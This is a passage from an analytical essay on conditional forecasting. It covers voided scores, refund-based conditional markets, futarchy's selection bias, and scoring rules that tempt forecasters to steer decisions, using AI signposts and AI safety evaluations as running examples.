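An October 2025 copy of Metaculus's general documentation gives the same rule, that Metaculus annuls the forecast for the branch that didn't occur. The documentation distinguishes annulled questions, where the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question failed, from ambiguous ones, where the facts are unclear. Metaculus scores neither kind. For the invented signpost, a year with no published 8-hour horizon would lead to annulment, while a dispute over whether a published figure met the criterion could lead to an ambiguous resolution. Metaculus introduced annulment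 in April 2023 and used "ambiguous" for both cases before then, so anyone counting failed conditions in its older records has to separate the two by hand.

Metaculus later allowed the child question to have a number or a date as its answer, so forecasters can predict when people will reach Mars if SpaceX reaches orbit and if it does not. The parent must still be a yes-or-no question, so a signpost needs a fixed threshold and deadline to serve as a parent.

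Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament that ran from 18 October 2023 to 31 December 2024, is the obvious source of evidence on how forecasters perform under this rule. Metaculus planned to add one conditional question a week, about 60 in all, but the tournament page lists 50. Participants forecast both branches of each question, so someone who answered everything gave 100 probabilities, of which Metaculus could score at most 50.

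Metaculus planned to recognize its "first champion of conditional forecasting" at the end of the Cup. A copy of the page from around January 2025 still described this plan but named no champion, and Metaculus does not seem to have published an analysis of the results. Such an analysis could show how many conditions were met and whether people forecast worse in the branches they considered unlikely. For now, the case for the void rule rests on the mathematics, with little evidence about how people behave under it.

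### A record with most of the tests missing

Suppose a forecaster publishes twenty independent conditional claims, and each condition has a 10% chance of being met. On average, the grader can score two of them. The chance that the grader can score none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the chance of scoring at most one is about 39%.

Two scores are very weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If a forecaster always says 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, the average Brier score over two tested claims has an 81% chance of being 0.01, with no misses, and an 18% chance of being 0.41, with one miss. A forecaster whose claims come true only 60% of the time still has a 36% chance of the excellent 0.01. The table below gives the chance that a forecaster who says 0.9 twenty times finishes with no recorded misses.

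| How often Y really follows X | All conditions met | Each condition has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 82% |
| 60% | 0.004% | 44% |
| 20% | practically zero | 19% |

A forecaster who puts the probability of Y given X at 90% when it is really 20% has about a one in five chance of a perfect record. If all twenty conditions had been met, a perfect record would have been practically impossible.

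These figures assume that the conditions are independent, but AI signposts such as longer task horizons, faster research and higher benchmark scores tend to arrive together because the same progress produces them. In the extreme case, all twenty claims depend on a single 10% event. The average number of scored claims is still two, but the grader has a 90% chance of scoring none and a 10% chance of scoring all twenty. Those twenty scores would all come from one course of events, so they would be much weaker evidence than twenty separate tests.

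The scored claims also overrepresent likely conditions, because each claim enters the record with probability P(X). A forecaster might make ten careful claims with conditions at 0.6 and no error, and ten wild ones with conditions at 0.05 and an error of 0.5. On average, six careful claims and 0.5 wild ones would be scored. The errors add an average of 0.125 per claim to the expected Brier score across all twenty claims, but only about 0.02 per claim in the scored record (0.5 × 0.25 / 6.5). Someone who trusts the forecaster's next wild claim because of this record is relying almost entirely on scores for careful ones.

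This selection does not bias the test of any single claim, because "Y if X" is a claim about cases where X occurs. It causes problems when a reader uses the tested claims to judge the untested ones, or compares two forecasters whose tested claims differ in difficulty. The term c(1 − c) adds 0.09 to the expected Brier score of an honest 0.9 and 0.25 to that of an honest 0.5, so a forecaster whose uncertain claims happen to be void will look more skilful.

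Conditional pairs fill the gaps in the record, but mostly with if-not forecasts. If each condition has a 10% chance of occurring, twenty pairs give about two scores for if branches and eighteen for if-not branches. Suppose two forecasters both give 0.9 for the if branch and 0.2 for the if-not branch, as A and B did. Both are right about the if-not branch, but only one is right about the if branch; for the other, the true probability there is 0.2. Their expected average scores are about 0.153 and 0.209. The difference of 0.056 is about one standard deviation of the chance variation in an average of twenty scores, so it would be easy to miss. Separate averages for the two branches would at least show that the if branch had been tested only twice.

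### Entering a void as zero

When a condition never occurs, the forecast has no score, and the meaning of the tempting substitute, zero, depends on the type of score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes three types based on the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, the Peer score compares it with the average of other people's forecasts on the same question, and the older Relative score compares it with their median.

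| Score | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|
| Brier score | a perfect forecast |
| Log score | a perfect forecast |
| Baseline score | no better than saying 50% |
| Peer score | level with the average of the other forecasters |
| Relative score | level with the median of the other forecasters |

Counting untested claims as zeros is a serious mistake under the Brier score, where zero is a perfect score. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty conditional claims a probability of 0.9, the conditions for only two of them occur, and one of those two claims fails. The average over the two tested claims is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. If the grader enters the eighteen untested claims as zeros, the average becomes 0.041, better than the 0.09 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect from twenty tested claims at 0.9. The forecaster could lower the average further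 by publishing more claims whose conditions are very unlikely to occur.

A Peer score of zero treats the forecaster as average on that question. This is less damaging but not neutral, because it lowers a good forecaster's average and raises a poor forecaster's. The Baseline score has a similar problem. The median Baseline score on resolved yes-or-no questions at Metaculus was +17 in November 2023, so a zero would be worse than usual for most participants.

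Leaving the cell empty and averaging over the tested claims is better, but it has a subtler flaw when conditions are related. Suppose a forecaster makes two claims. If the first signpost fires, the second fires half the time. The first outcome then has a 0.9 chance if both signposts fire and a 0.5 chance if only the first does, so the honest forecast given the first signpost is 0.7. But the score on this claim makes up the whole average when it is the only one tested and half the average when both are. The case with the 0.5 chance therefore counts double, and the report with the best expected average Brier score is about 0.63:

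(0.5 × ½ × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.5) / (0.5 × ½ + 0.5 × 1) = 0.633

Although each individual score is proper, forecasters can improve their expected average by reporting probabilities slightly different from the ones they believe. When a question resolves early, Metaculus guards against a similar problem by averaging scores over the question's planned lifetime, with zeros for the remaining days. It does this because the score stays proper only if the weights in the average are fixed in advance.

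Adding up the scores avoids the problem, since each tested claim has the same weight whatever happens to the others. Metaculus ranks participants in its newer tournaments by the sum of their Peer scores, weighted by question, and a question they didn't forecast contributes zero. If a void also contributes zero to such a sum, it neither helps nor hurts the forecaster. With a sum of Brier scores, where lower is better, a tested claim can only add to the total, so a forecaster who is free to choose the questions would do best by choosing conditions that never occur.

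Even a sum of Peer scores influences which claims people make. A forecaster who expects to beat the others by 10 points on a tested claim can expect 6 points if the condition has a 0.6 chance and 1 point if it has a 0.1 chance. Skilled forecasters therefore gain most from claims with likely conditions, while forecasters who expect to do worse than average lose least on claims with unlikely ones. A published record should list, next to the score, the number of claims made, the probability given to each condition and the number of claims tested. Readers could then see that a forecaster who made twenty claims like B's had expected only about two of them to be tested.

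## Refunds in conditional markets and their effect on prices

Traders can apply the void rule to money as well as to scores. In a conditional market on A and B's example, a contract pays $1 if X and Y both happen and nothing if X happens without Y, and the exchange refunds the price if X doesn't happen. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!*, a July 2026 blog post, describes such a contract on an election in Maine. The contract would pay $1 if the Democrats won after their candidate Graham Platner dropped out, and buyers would get their money back if he stayed.

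If p is the price and c is the probability of Y if X happens, the buyer gains 1 − p when X and Y both happen, loses p when X happens alone, and breaks even otherwise:

expected profit = P(X) × [c × (1 − p) − (1 − c) × p] = P(X) × (c − p)

This is zero when p equals c, whatever P(X) is. A and B would both pay up to 90 cents, although A thinks X is six times as likely as B does. Traders buy if they think c is above the price and sell if they think it is below, so the price should settle near their shared estimate of P(Y if X). As Marginal Revolution points out, a trader doesn't need a view on whether Platner will drop out.

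The result assumes that traders care only about expected profit, pay no fees and lose nothing by having their money tied up. It also assumes that the exchange refunds the contract if and only if X does not occur.

### Too little profit in unlikely conditions

Suppose the contract trades at 50 cents and a trader is sure that it should trade at 60. If P(X) is 0.05, the expected profit from buying it is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 cents. The same 50 cents in a savings account at 4% would earn 2 cents in a year, so the trader has no reason to correct the price.

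If a trader's money stays tied up for a year, a 50-cent price is worth correcting only when the error is larger than two cents divided by P(X), the probability that the condition occurs.

| P(X) | Smallest error worth correcting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 cents |
| 0.6 (forecaster A) | 3.3 cents |
| 0.1 (forecaster B) | 20 cents |
| 0.05 | 40 cents |
| 0.04 | 50 cents |

When P(X) is 0.04, a buyer at 50 cents breaks even only if Y is certain to follow X. If X is less likely than that, the price could stay at 50 cents for a year even if every trader knew the right price was 100. A trader therefore needs to estimate P(X) to decide whether the trade is worth making.

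The timing of the refund also affects whether traders correct a price. If the contract on the 8-hour horizon trades at 50 cents at the start of 2027, B expects to gain 0.1 × 40 = 4 cents by buying it. Two years of interest on 50 cents comes to 4.1 cents, so B should not buy if the exchange holds the money until the end of 2028. If the exchange refunds buyers as soon as the deadline for X passes at the end of 2027, the expected interest cost falls to about 2.2 cents and the trade becomes worthwhile. Paying interest on deposits would remove this cost.

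Manifold, a platform where people trade mostly with play money, raised the same objection in its newsletter in 2025. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes a hypothetical market on whether a candidate's election would lead to war by 2030. The price is 50%, a trader thinks it should be 80%, and the candidate has an even chance of winning. The newsletter concludes that the trade isn't worth making when savings accounts pay 4%. I think this overstates the problem. By the trader's estimate, 50 cents becomes 65 cents on average, a 30% gain over five years, or about 5.4% a year. Cautious traders might still stay away, but lost interest discourages trading far less when the condition has even odds than when it has a 5% chance.

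### When bad news triggers the refund

Prices also go wrong when the exchange is more likely to refund a losing contract than a winning one. Let a be the chance of a refund if Y is going to happen, and b the chance of a refund if it is not. The buyer then gains 1 − p with probability c(1 − a) and loses p with probability (1 − c)(1 − b), which gives a break-even price of

p = c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − b)]

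If a and b are equal, this reduces to p = c. If b is larger, the price rises above c, because buyers get refunds on some bets they would otherwise have lost.

The Manifold user dreev, in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A*, gives two examples ("N/A" is Manifold's label for a cancelled market). In the first, someone creates a market on whether they would be happy with Apple's virtual-reality headset and promises to cancel it if traders convince them not to buy one. A trader who expects regret can lose money by being wrong but can't make any by being right, so the price drifts upwards. In the second, the creator of a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas bets heavily on yes. When no aliens come, the creator starts an argument about what "aliens" meant and proposes refunding everyone as the fair solution. dreev suggests that a refund should be equally likely under every outcome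 the market is meant to distinguish, which is the condition a = b.

A signpost contract could fail in the same way. Suppose METR publishes a horizon barely above 8 hours and the true chance of a doubling in research speed is 0.6. If the doubling comes, the buyers have no reason to complain. If it doesn't, they argue that the figure never met the criterion, with a 50% chance of winning a refund. The break-even price is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75, so a reader who takes the price as P(Y if X) will overestimate it by 15 points.

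The best-known dispute about refunds concerns futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by comparing conditional prices. Traders bet on how well each option would turn out, the decision-maker chooses the option with the best price, and the exchange refunds bets on the others. In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued that futarchy has a fundamental flaw, because the prices don't show what each option would cause.

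Dynomight gives the example of a bent coin that, as far as anyone can tell, lands heads 40% of the time. A seller offers a contract that pays $1 for heads, but has the coin laser-scanned after the sale and refunds the price unless the scan shows that heads is more likely than tails. Suppose the coin's true chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. The bet goes ahead only if it is 60%, so the contract is worth 60 cents even though the buyer's estimate for the coin is 40%.

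### Bolton Bailey's coins

Dynomight also described a pair of coins, which the Manifold user Bolton Bailey turned into a real market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. According to Dynomight's account, quoted in Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Bailey would reveal the true nature of coin B 24 hours before the markets closed and then flip whichever coin had the higher price. Contracts on that coin would pay $1 if it landed heads, and traders on the other coin would get their money back.

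Coin A is slightly better, but a contract on coin B is worth more. If coin B always lands heads, its price goes up, Bailey flips it and the buyers win. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, Bailey flips coin A and the buyers of coin B get a refund. Assuming the market always goes ahead after good news, a is zero and the break-even price of coin B is

p = 0.59 / [0.59 + 0.41 × (1 − b)]

| Chance of a refund after bad news (b) | Break-even price of coin B |
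|---|---|
| 0% | $0.59 |
| 4% | $0.60 |
| 50% | $0.74 |
| 84% | $0.90 |
| 100% | $1.00 |

A 4% chance of a refund after bad news is enough to make coin B's price equal coin A's. In the market, traders bid coin B up to about $0.90, which implies they saw an 84% chance of a refund after bad news. The rules made a refund in that case almost certain, so the price should have been closer to $1. The shortfall could reflect doubts about how the market would run or a reluctance to tie up 90 cents for a small gain, and one market isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to bring the prices back into line, but *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that the gap remained.

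A commenter on Dynomight's post objected that the distortion affects only options that are unlikely to win. The commenter's example was a market on cancer treatments, one of which was cutting off the patient's left leg. That is the best treatment if certain scans come back a particular way, which has a 1% chance of happening, and a terrible one otherwise. Traders can safely bid that contract up, because the exchange will refund them unless the scans favour it. But once their own bids could get the treatment chosen, they lose that protection and should stop. This argument works when prices alone decide what happens, so it fails for Bailey's coins. Coin B was already ahead, but its buyers were still protected because the announcement could cancel their bets later.

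### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that the price of coin B was badly biased. He says the bias arose because new information arrived after traders set the price but before anyone made the decision. *Decision Selection Bias*, on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes the result as a gap between the outcome expected given a decision and the outcome the decision would cause. Hanson had been discussing the problem since 1999. His remedies are to let people with inside information trade and to announce the time of the decision just before making it, so that traders needn't allow for later news. He also notes that prices conditional on randomly made decisions avoid the bias.

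The Manifold market fits this diagnosis. Dynomight acknowledged that the closing prices reflected the coins' true chances once Bailey had revealed the nature of coin B. Dynomight then proposed a harder version in which someone draws a number from 1 to 30 every day. A 1 ends the market immediately, a 2 reveals the nature of coin B, and any other number changes nothing. The decision and the announcement are equally likely to come first, so b is 0.5 and coin B should trade at 74 cents right up to the decision. Anyone who followed the prices would then flip the worse coin.

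Hanson would solve this by opening a new market just before each possible decision, with three options: flip coin A, flip coin B or wait. No news can then arrive between the price and the decision, so coin B should trade at 59 cents. I think he is right about the coins, but his solution makes it less profitable to correct errors. Each day's contract on coin B has at most a 1 in 30 chance of taking effect, so a trader who corrects a ten-cent error can expect to earn at most a third of a cent per contract. The trader loses little interest over one day but still has to spend time on the trade.

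*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* defends futarchy on different grounds, calling the coin market artificial. Traders knew the exact odds, they knew that someone would reveal the answer before the close, and the market's own prices determined which coin to flip. Only the second condition is essential to the overpricing. A trader with a rough guess of 59% would also overpay for coin B, and so would one who expected a committee to choose after hearing the news. The newsletter's better argument is that real options are rarely only one percentage point apart. If coin A landed heads 80% of the time, the chance of a refund after bad news would have to exceed 64% before coin B cost more.

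The newsletter also describes a success, in which Manifold traders used conditional markets to choose their moves in a rock-paper-scissors match and won 4–3. Their opponent, a user called Tumbles, committed to each move before the markets opened. Random choices would win such a match half the time, so the result is hardly evidence for either side.

The timing solution is little use for a signpost, because nobody schedules when X will occur, but a signpost contract may not need it. If the exchange refunds buyers only when X doesn't occur, the price is P(Y if X), which is what A and B set out to forecast. That probability takes into account anything we would learn about the world from X occurring. Dynomight's objection applies when a reader treats the price as the effect of causing X. For example, a developer who rushed a model through METR's tests to reach 8 hours sooner shouldn't expect that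 to make Y 90% likely.

Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can make traders bid their full beliefs if the exchange refunds bets below some price. If two traders disagree only about what would have happened in the cases where the exchange cancels the market, any payout formula gives both the same expected profit, so they will pay the same price even though their overall probabilities differ. Boeken and colleagues proved a similar limit for scores. Leaving out beliefs about the cancelled cases is a serious problem for someone choosing between policies, but a called-off bet on a signpost is supposed to leave them out.

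### Taking back a trader's profits

In an ordinary prediction market, someone who buys a share at 50 cents and sells it at 75 keeps the 25-cent gain whatever happens later. In a market that refunds trades when its condition fails, the trader keeps the gain only if the condition occurs. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (Bailey, 2025) describes a trader who buys 100 shares for €50, sells them for €75 once the rest of the market comes to agree, and withdraws the money. If the condition then fails, the platform has to undo every trade, including this trader's.

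If the trader keeps the profit, the pot is too small to refund everyone else. The 100 shares began with €100 in the pot, €50 from the trader and €50 from someone who took the other side. When the condition fails, the person who bought the shares from the trader for €75 is owed €75, and the person on the other side is owed €50. These refunds total €125, and the €25 shortfall is the trader's profit.

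A commenter on Anders_H's 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* suggested three ways to deal with the shortfall, after at first seeing no difficulty because bookmakers routinely call off bets on rained-out games. The exchange could block withdrawals until the contract settles, use trading fees to cover the loss, or pay refunds only as far as its funds allow. Blocking withdrawals keeps prices undistorted but ties up even more capital. Bailey points out that it also stops traders from betting their profits elsewhere, which makes them less likely to trade on the condition at all.

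Even a small shortfall in refunds can leave large pricing errors uncorrected. Suppose the exchange returns 90% of each trader's stake when X fails. B, who gives the outcome a probability of 0.9 if X occurs and gives X a probability of 0.1, expects a 90% chance of losing a tenth of the stake. B would buy only at 47 cents or less and take the other side only at 95 cents or more, so B would not correct any price in between. For A the range is much narrower, from about 84 to 91 cents.

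Even with full refunds, the possibility of cancellation reduces the expected reward for trading early. If a trader finds good evidence and moves a price from 50 to 75 cents, they can expect to keep 25 × 0.6 = 15 cents of profit per share using A's 60% estimate of X, but only 2.5 cents using B's 10% estimate. dreev says that clawing back profits always takes people by surprise, which suggests that many traders don't allow for cancellation when they bet.

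### Dividing one price by another

Bailey proposes a market without refunds. Traders buy and sell four kinds of share, one for each combination of X or not X with Y or not Y, and the share for the combination that happens pays €1. Hanson, in *Conditional Markets*, earlier divided a dollar in the same way between war or no war and moving troops or not. Readers can work out the conditional probability from the prices:

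P(Y if X) = price of "X and Y" / (price of "X and Y" + price of "X without Y")

If the prices matched B's beliefs, "X and Y" would cost 9 cents and "X without Y" 1 cent, so the implied probability of Y given X would be 9 / 10 = 0.9.

Traders can still make a bet that returns their stake if X fails. If X has a 10% chance and the conditional price of Y is 50%, a trader with €50 can spend €45 on 50 shares of each kind that pays when X fails, and €5 on 100 shares of "X and Y". The trader gets €50 back if X fails and €100 if X and Y both happen. The refund contract is inefficient for an unlikely condition because nine-tenths of the money only pays for the refund.

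A trader who doesn't need the refund can avoid paying for it by buying only "X and Y". In the earlier example, P(X) was 0.05 and the conditional price was 50 cents when it should have been 60. A share of "X and Y" then costs 2.5 cents and is worth 3. The expected profit is still half a cent, but a year's interest on 2.5 cents is only a tenth of a cent, so the trade is now profitable. If the conditional price is too high, the trader can buy "X without Y" just as cheaply.

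The drawback is that the trader is now betting on X as well. The trader loses the stake 97% of the time, and if P(X) is really 0.04, the share is worth only 2.4 cents, so buying it loses money on average. Bailey also worries that few people will trade the shares of an unlikely option, and that publishing the option's low probability might discourage traders from correcting its conditional price.

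Early profits are safer under this design because the exchange never has to ask for them back. When Bailey's trader sells at 75%, they end up with their original money and 25 shares of each kind that can pay if X happens. Together those shares pay €25 if X happens, and with X at 10% the trader can sell them immediately for €2.50.

The ratio's main weakness is its sensitivity to small pricing errors. If "X and Y" trades at 0.045 and X trades at 0.05 in a separate market, the implied P(Y if X) is 0.9. The table shows how this probability changes when one price is off by a cent.

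| Prices used | Implied P(Y if X) |
|---|---|
| "X and Y" 0.045, X 0.05 | 0.9 |
| "X and Y" 0.035, X 0.05 | 0.7 |
| "X and Y" 0.055, X 0.05 | 1.1 |
| "X and Y" 0.055, "X without Y" 0.005 | 0.92 |
| "X and Y" 0.045, "X without Y" 0.015 | 0.75 |

A probability of 1.1 is impossible, and traders could profit from it by buying X and selling "X and Y". In the four-share market the ratio can't exceed 1, because its denominator includes the numerator. It is still unreliable, since one extra cent on "X without Y" lowers it by 15 points, as the last row shows. When P(X) is 0.6, a one-cent error in the price of "X and Y" changes the answer by less than two points in either design. For conditions as unlikely as 5%, neither a refund price nor a ratio is accurate enough to quote to the nearest ten points.

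Removing the refund doesn't make the price measure a causal effect either. Anders_H imagines an American election in which the chance of a nuclear attack is known to be 2/7, whoever wins. Whether Kim Jong-un stays in power influences both the attack and the election result, so the two are correlated even though neither causes the other. The probability that Clinton wins and the US is attacked is 1/7, and the probability that Clinton wins is 3/7, so the probability of an attack given a Clinton win is 1/3. For Jeb Bush, it is 1/4. Voters who used these ratios would prefer Bush, although their choice doesn't affect the risk.

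One can also infer something about a conditional without a joint market. When a scandal raised Platner's chance of dropping out by 87 points in a day, the Democrats' chance of winning rose by 9. Marginal Revolution divides 9 by 0.87 and concludes that his departure would add about 10 points. For a signpost, this method estimates the difference between the if and if-not branches, which is 0.7 for A and B, but not the level of either branch. It also assumes that the news affected Y only through X. A surprising AI result would often violate that assumption, because traders would learn from it about research speed directly as well as about the next task horizon.

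### Prices on human extinction from AI

Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100* has eight prices for the chance that AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, each under a different condition. The conditions come from a Forecasting Research Institute study with 21 AI experts, which Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) also drew on. Six of the prices form pairs, one if the condition happens and one if it doesn't. In May 2026 the prices were as follows.

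| Condition | Price if it happens | Price if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Someone shuts down an AI system for power-seeking before 2050 | 45% | 13% |

The other two prices were 66% if an AI catastrophe before 2050 meets an insufficient response and 4% if the response is adequate.

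These prices are barely consistent. The overall probability of the outcome is a weighted average of the two prices in each pair, so it must lie between them. It is at most 13% by the revenue pair and at least 13% by the shutdown pair, so it must be exactly 13%. Anyone who accepts that figure must be certain that revenue will keep doubling and that nobody will shut down an AI system for seeking power. They must also accept a 19% chance of an AI-caused administrative disempowerment before 2030. Few people would hold all three views.

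Someone could in principle profit by correcting this, but hardly anyone has tried. The figures at the top of the page appear to show two traders, about 4,000 units of play money available for trading, and 230 units traded. Manifold offers new users 1,000 units, so one newcomer could outspend everyone who has traded in this market so far.

Real money might not help much, because the market doesn't close until 2100. Suppose a trader thinks the 8% price should be 2% and bets against the outcome. The trader risks 92 cents for an expected profit of at most six cents, while the same 92 cents at 4% interest would grow to nearly $17 by 2100. To exit earlier, the trader would have to find someone to take over the position. Buyers have even less incentive to trade, since their contracts pay out in a world with fewer than 5,000 people.

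Forecasters on Metaculus, who lock up no money, gave the same outcome a much lower probability. The question in lbiii (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, has no condition, and in October 2025 the forecast from 76 people stood at 2%, below all eight Manifold prices. If that forecast is right, at least one price in every pair must be too high. But the Metaculus question doesn't close until 2100 either, so neither the forecast nor the prices can be checked yet.

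## Forecasts that change whether the condition occurs

The void rule rewards honesty as long as the forecaster's report doesn't change P(X). The report can change P(X) when the people who read it also decide whether X happens. For example, an AI developer might ask a tester what would happen if it released a model, and release it only if the answer is reassuring. The tester's report then affects both which forecast the grader scores and what score it gets.

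### Steering towards the easier forecast

The standard example comes from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm, and Boeken and colleagues adapt it. A decision-maker chooses between two options by taking whichever has the higher forecast. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second 25%, and the forecaster knows both figures. The grader then applies the Brier score to the forecast for the chosen option and voids the other forecast. Boeken and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the score, so that higher is better.

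An honest forecaster reports 0.5 and 0.25. The decision-maker takes the first option, and the expected score is −0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.2 and 0.25 instead, the decision-maker takes the second option, and the expected score is

−[0.25 × (0.75)² + 0.75 × (0.25)²] = −0.1875

or about −0.19, which is better. The false 0.2 was for the option that nobody took, so no result can expose it. The forecast that the grader does check, 0.25, is exactly right. The forecaster ends up with a better score and an accurate record, while the decision-maker's chance of success has halved.

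Lying can improve the forecaster's expected score here because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. Even a forecast that gives the true probability has a worse expected Brier score when that probability is 50% than when it is 25%. Normally the forecaster can't choose which question is scored, but here the forecast affects which condition occurs, and so which question is scored. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. By announcing a terrible jam there, the forecaster sends every driver to Route B, where traffic is easier to predict.

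Scores that compare forecasters with each other create a second motive. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy and pays experts for improving on the previous forecast. That forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The company then has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of 2/5. A Peer score on Metaculus could tempt forecasters in the same way if readers acted on the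 forecasts, because forecasters expect to gain most in the branch where they think everyone else is most wrong.

### What an ordinary score cannot guarantee

Making forecasts conditional solves one problem, which is that a forecast can make itself wrong by influencing a decision. Suppose policymakers impose social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%, and many cases occur if and only if there is no distancing. No unconditional forecast can then be correct, since a high one leads to distancing that prevents the cases and a low one lets them happen. But a pair of conditional forecasts, giving a 100% chance of many cases without distancing and a 0% chance with it, is correct whatever the policymakers do. Boeken and colleagues show that this works when the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

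The forecaster's incentives are harder to fix. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, applied to the branch that occurs, makes honest forecasting the best strategy for every way readers might turn forecasts into decisions. The theorem assumes that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. It covers both readers who always leave every option some chance of being chosen and readers whose choice is fully determined by the forecast. It applies to any rule under which an imperfect forecast of an easy question can score better than a perfect forecast of a hard one, as with the Brier and log scores. Giving every forecast the same score would avoid the problem, but forecasters would then have no incentive to be accurate.

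The theorem is stronger than the example with two options because it implies that even the forecast the grader scores may be dishonest. Suppose a funder backs a new project only if its forecast chance of success is at least 0.2, and otherwise backs an established project with a 50% chance. The forecaster believes the new project's chance is 0.1. An honest report leads the funder to back the established project, where the expected Brier penalty is 0.25 (in the usual form, where lower is better). A report of 0.2 gets the new project funded, with an expected penalty of only 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.10. If the funder followed this policy nine times in ten and did the opposite one time in ten, the expected penalty would be 0.234 for the honest report and 0.115 for the false one, so a little randomness alone doesn't make honesty the better strategy.

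Influential forecasts can still be honest, but by the theorem, a grader who doesn't know how readers reach their decisions can't rely on the scoring rule to keep forecasters honest. Forecasters A and B have little opportunity to exploit this, because their forecasts are unlikely to affect whether METR publishes an 8-hour horizon.

### Giving every option some chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011). The decision-maker chooses by lottery, which may strongly favour the best-looking option but must give every option some chance. The grader then divides the score by the chosen option's chance, which is known from the lottery, as in the weighting already described for unlikely conditions. If an option with a 10% chance is chosen, its score is multiplied by ten. The forecaster therefore expects the same total score whichever option is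 the favourite, and gains nothing by steering the decision.

The table applies this to the two-option example. The lottery gives the option with the higher forecast a 90% chance and the other a 10% chance. Lower scores are better.

| Grading method | Honest report (0.5 and 0.25) | False report (0.2 and 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| No lottery, ordinary score | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| Lottery, ordinary score | 0.244 | 0.203 |
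| Lottery, score divided by the option's chance | 0.438 | 0.528 |

With the lottery alone, the forecaster still gains by lying. Dividing the score makes honesty better by 0.09, the square of the false report's 0.3 error.

However, this makes the score much noisier. The honest forecaster gets 0.28 when the favourite comes up, but either 0.63 or 5.63 when the other option does. The standard deviation of a single score rises from 0.07 to 0.84. A grader comparing average scores would need nearly 1,300 decisions from each forecaster before the expected gap between the honest one and the liar reached two standard errors.

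The decision-maker also has to take the worse-looking option one time in ten. When the scores are payments, as in a market, Chen and colleagues show that the decision-maker's largest possible loss has no limit if an option's chance of being chosen can be arbitrarily close to zero. They also calculate the smallest chance that a budget allows. A decision-maker who has $1,000 to spend and might owe $50 on an option, before that payment is multiplied, must give the option at least a 5% chance.

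A market can use the same method without refunds. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes a design in which a contract on an option with a 10% chance of being taken pays $10 if the decision-maker takes the option and the outcome follows. If c is the chance of the outcome given the option, the contract is worth 0.1 × 10 × c = c dollars, the same as an ordinary refund contract that pays $1. But the buyer has at least a 90% chance of losing the whole stake. Traders don't need to know each option's chance of being taken, provided they trust that it is above zero.

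The lottery may be unnecessary if forecasters can't see each other's reports. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) argues that when people report at the same time, none of them knows which option the combined reports will favour. Under some technical conditions, each forecaster then sees every option as having some chance of being chosen, even if the decision-maker follows a fixed rule.

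Another approach is to reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. In the example with two options, a forecaster who earns one point for a success wants the decision-maker to take the better option, but expects the same score whether they report 0.3 or 0.5 for it. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small accuracy bonus, worth less than the difference between the options. If the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − Brier score), an honest forecaster expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, while one who lies to get the worse option chosen expects 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.41. This is a sensible way to reward an adviser but a poor public record of accuracy, because most of the total depends on how good the options were, and the forecast for the rejected option still goes unchecked.

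### What AI developers could leave to chance

Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each test. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to grade, they neglect the others. The assistant therefore has to give every question some chance of being graded, and give more weight to the ones that were less likely to be chosen.

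A developer without time to run every safety evaluation is in much the same position. Suppose a tester forecasts the results of 20 evaluations and the developer can run four. If the developer runs the four with the most alarming forecasts, the tester can improve their score by making alarming forecasts for the tests that are easiest to predict. Choosing the four at random gives each test a 20% chance of being run, and multiplying each score by five gives the tester the same reason to be honest about all 20. If one test is too important to skip, the developer can always run it and choose the others at random. Developers could also randomize which of two comparable safeguards a group of users gets, or which customers get early access, since they lose little whichever option is chosen.

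Decision makers can't use a lottery for a decision that matters a great deal. Chen and colleagues concede that committing to the lottery is "simply not credible behavior" even in the milder case of a manager who must sometimes hire the slower of two programmers. A developer that believed a model was dangerous would occasionally have to release it to give its forecasters a reason to be honest. Nobody can use a lottery to decide whether AI systems reach an 8-hour horizon.

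### Forecasters who want a particular decision

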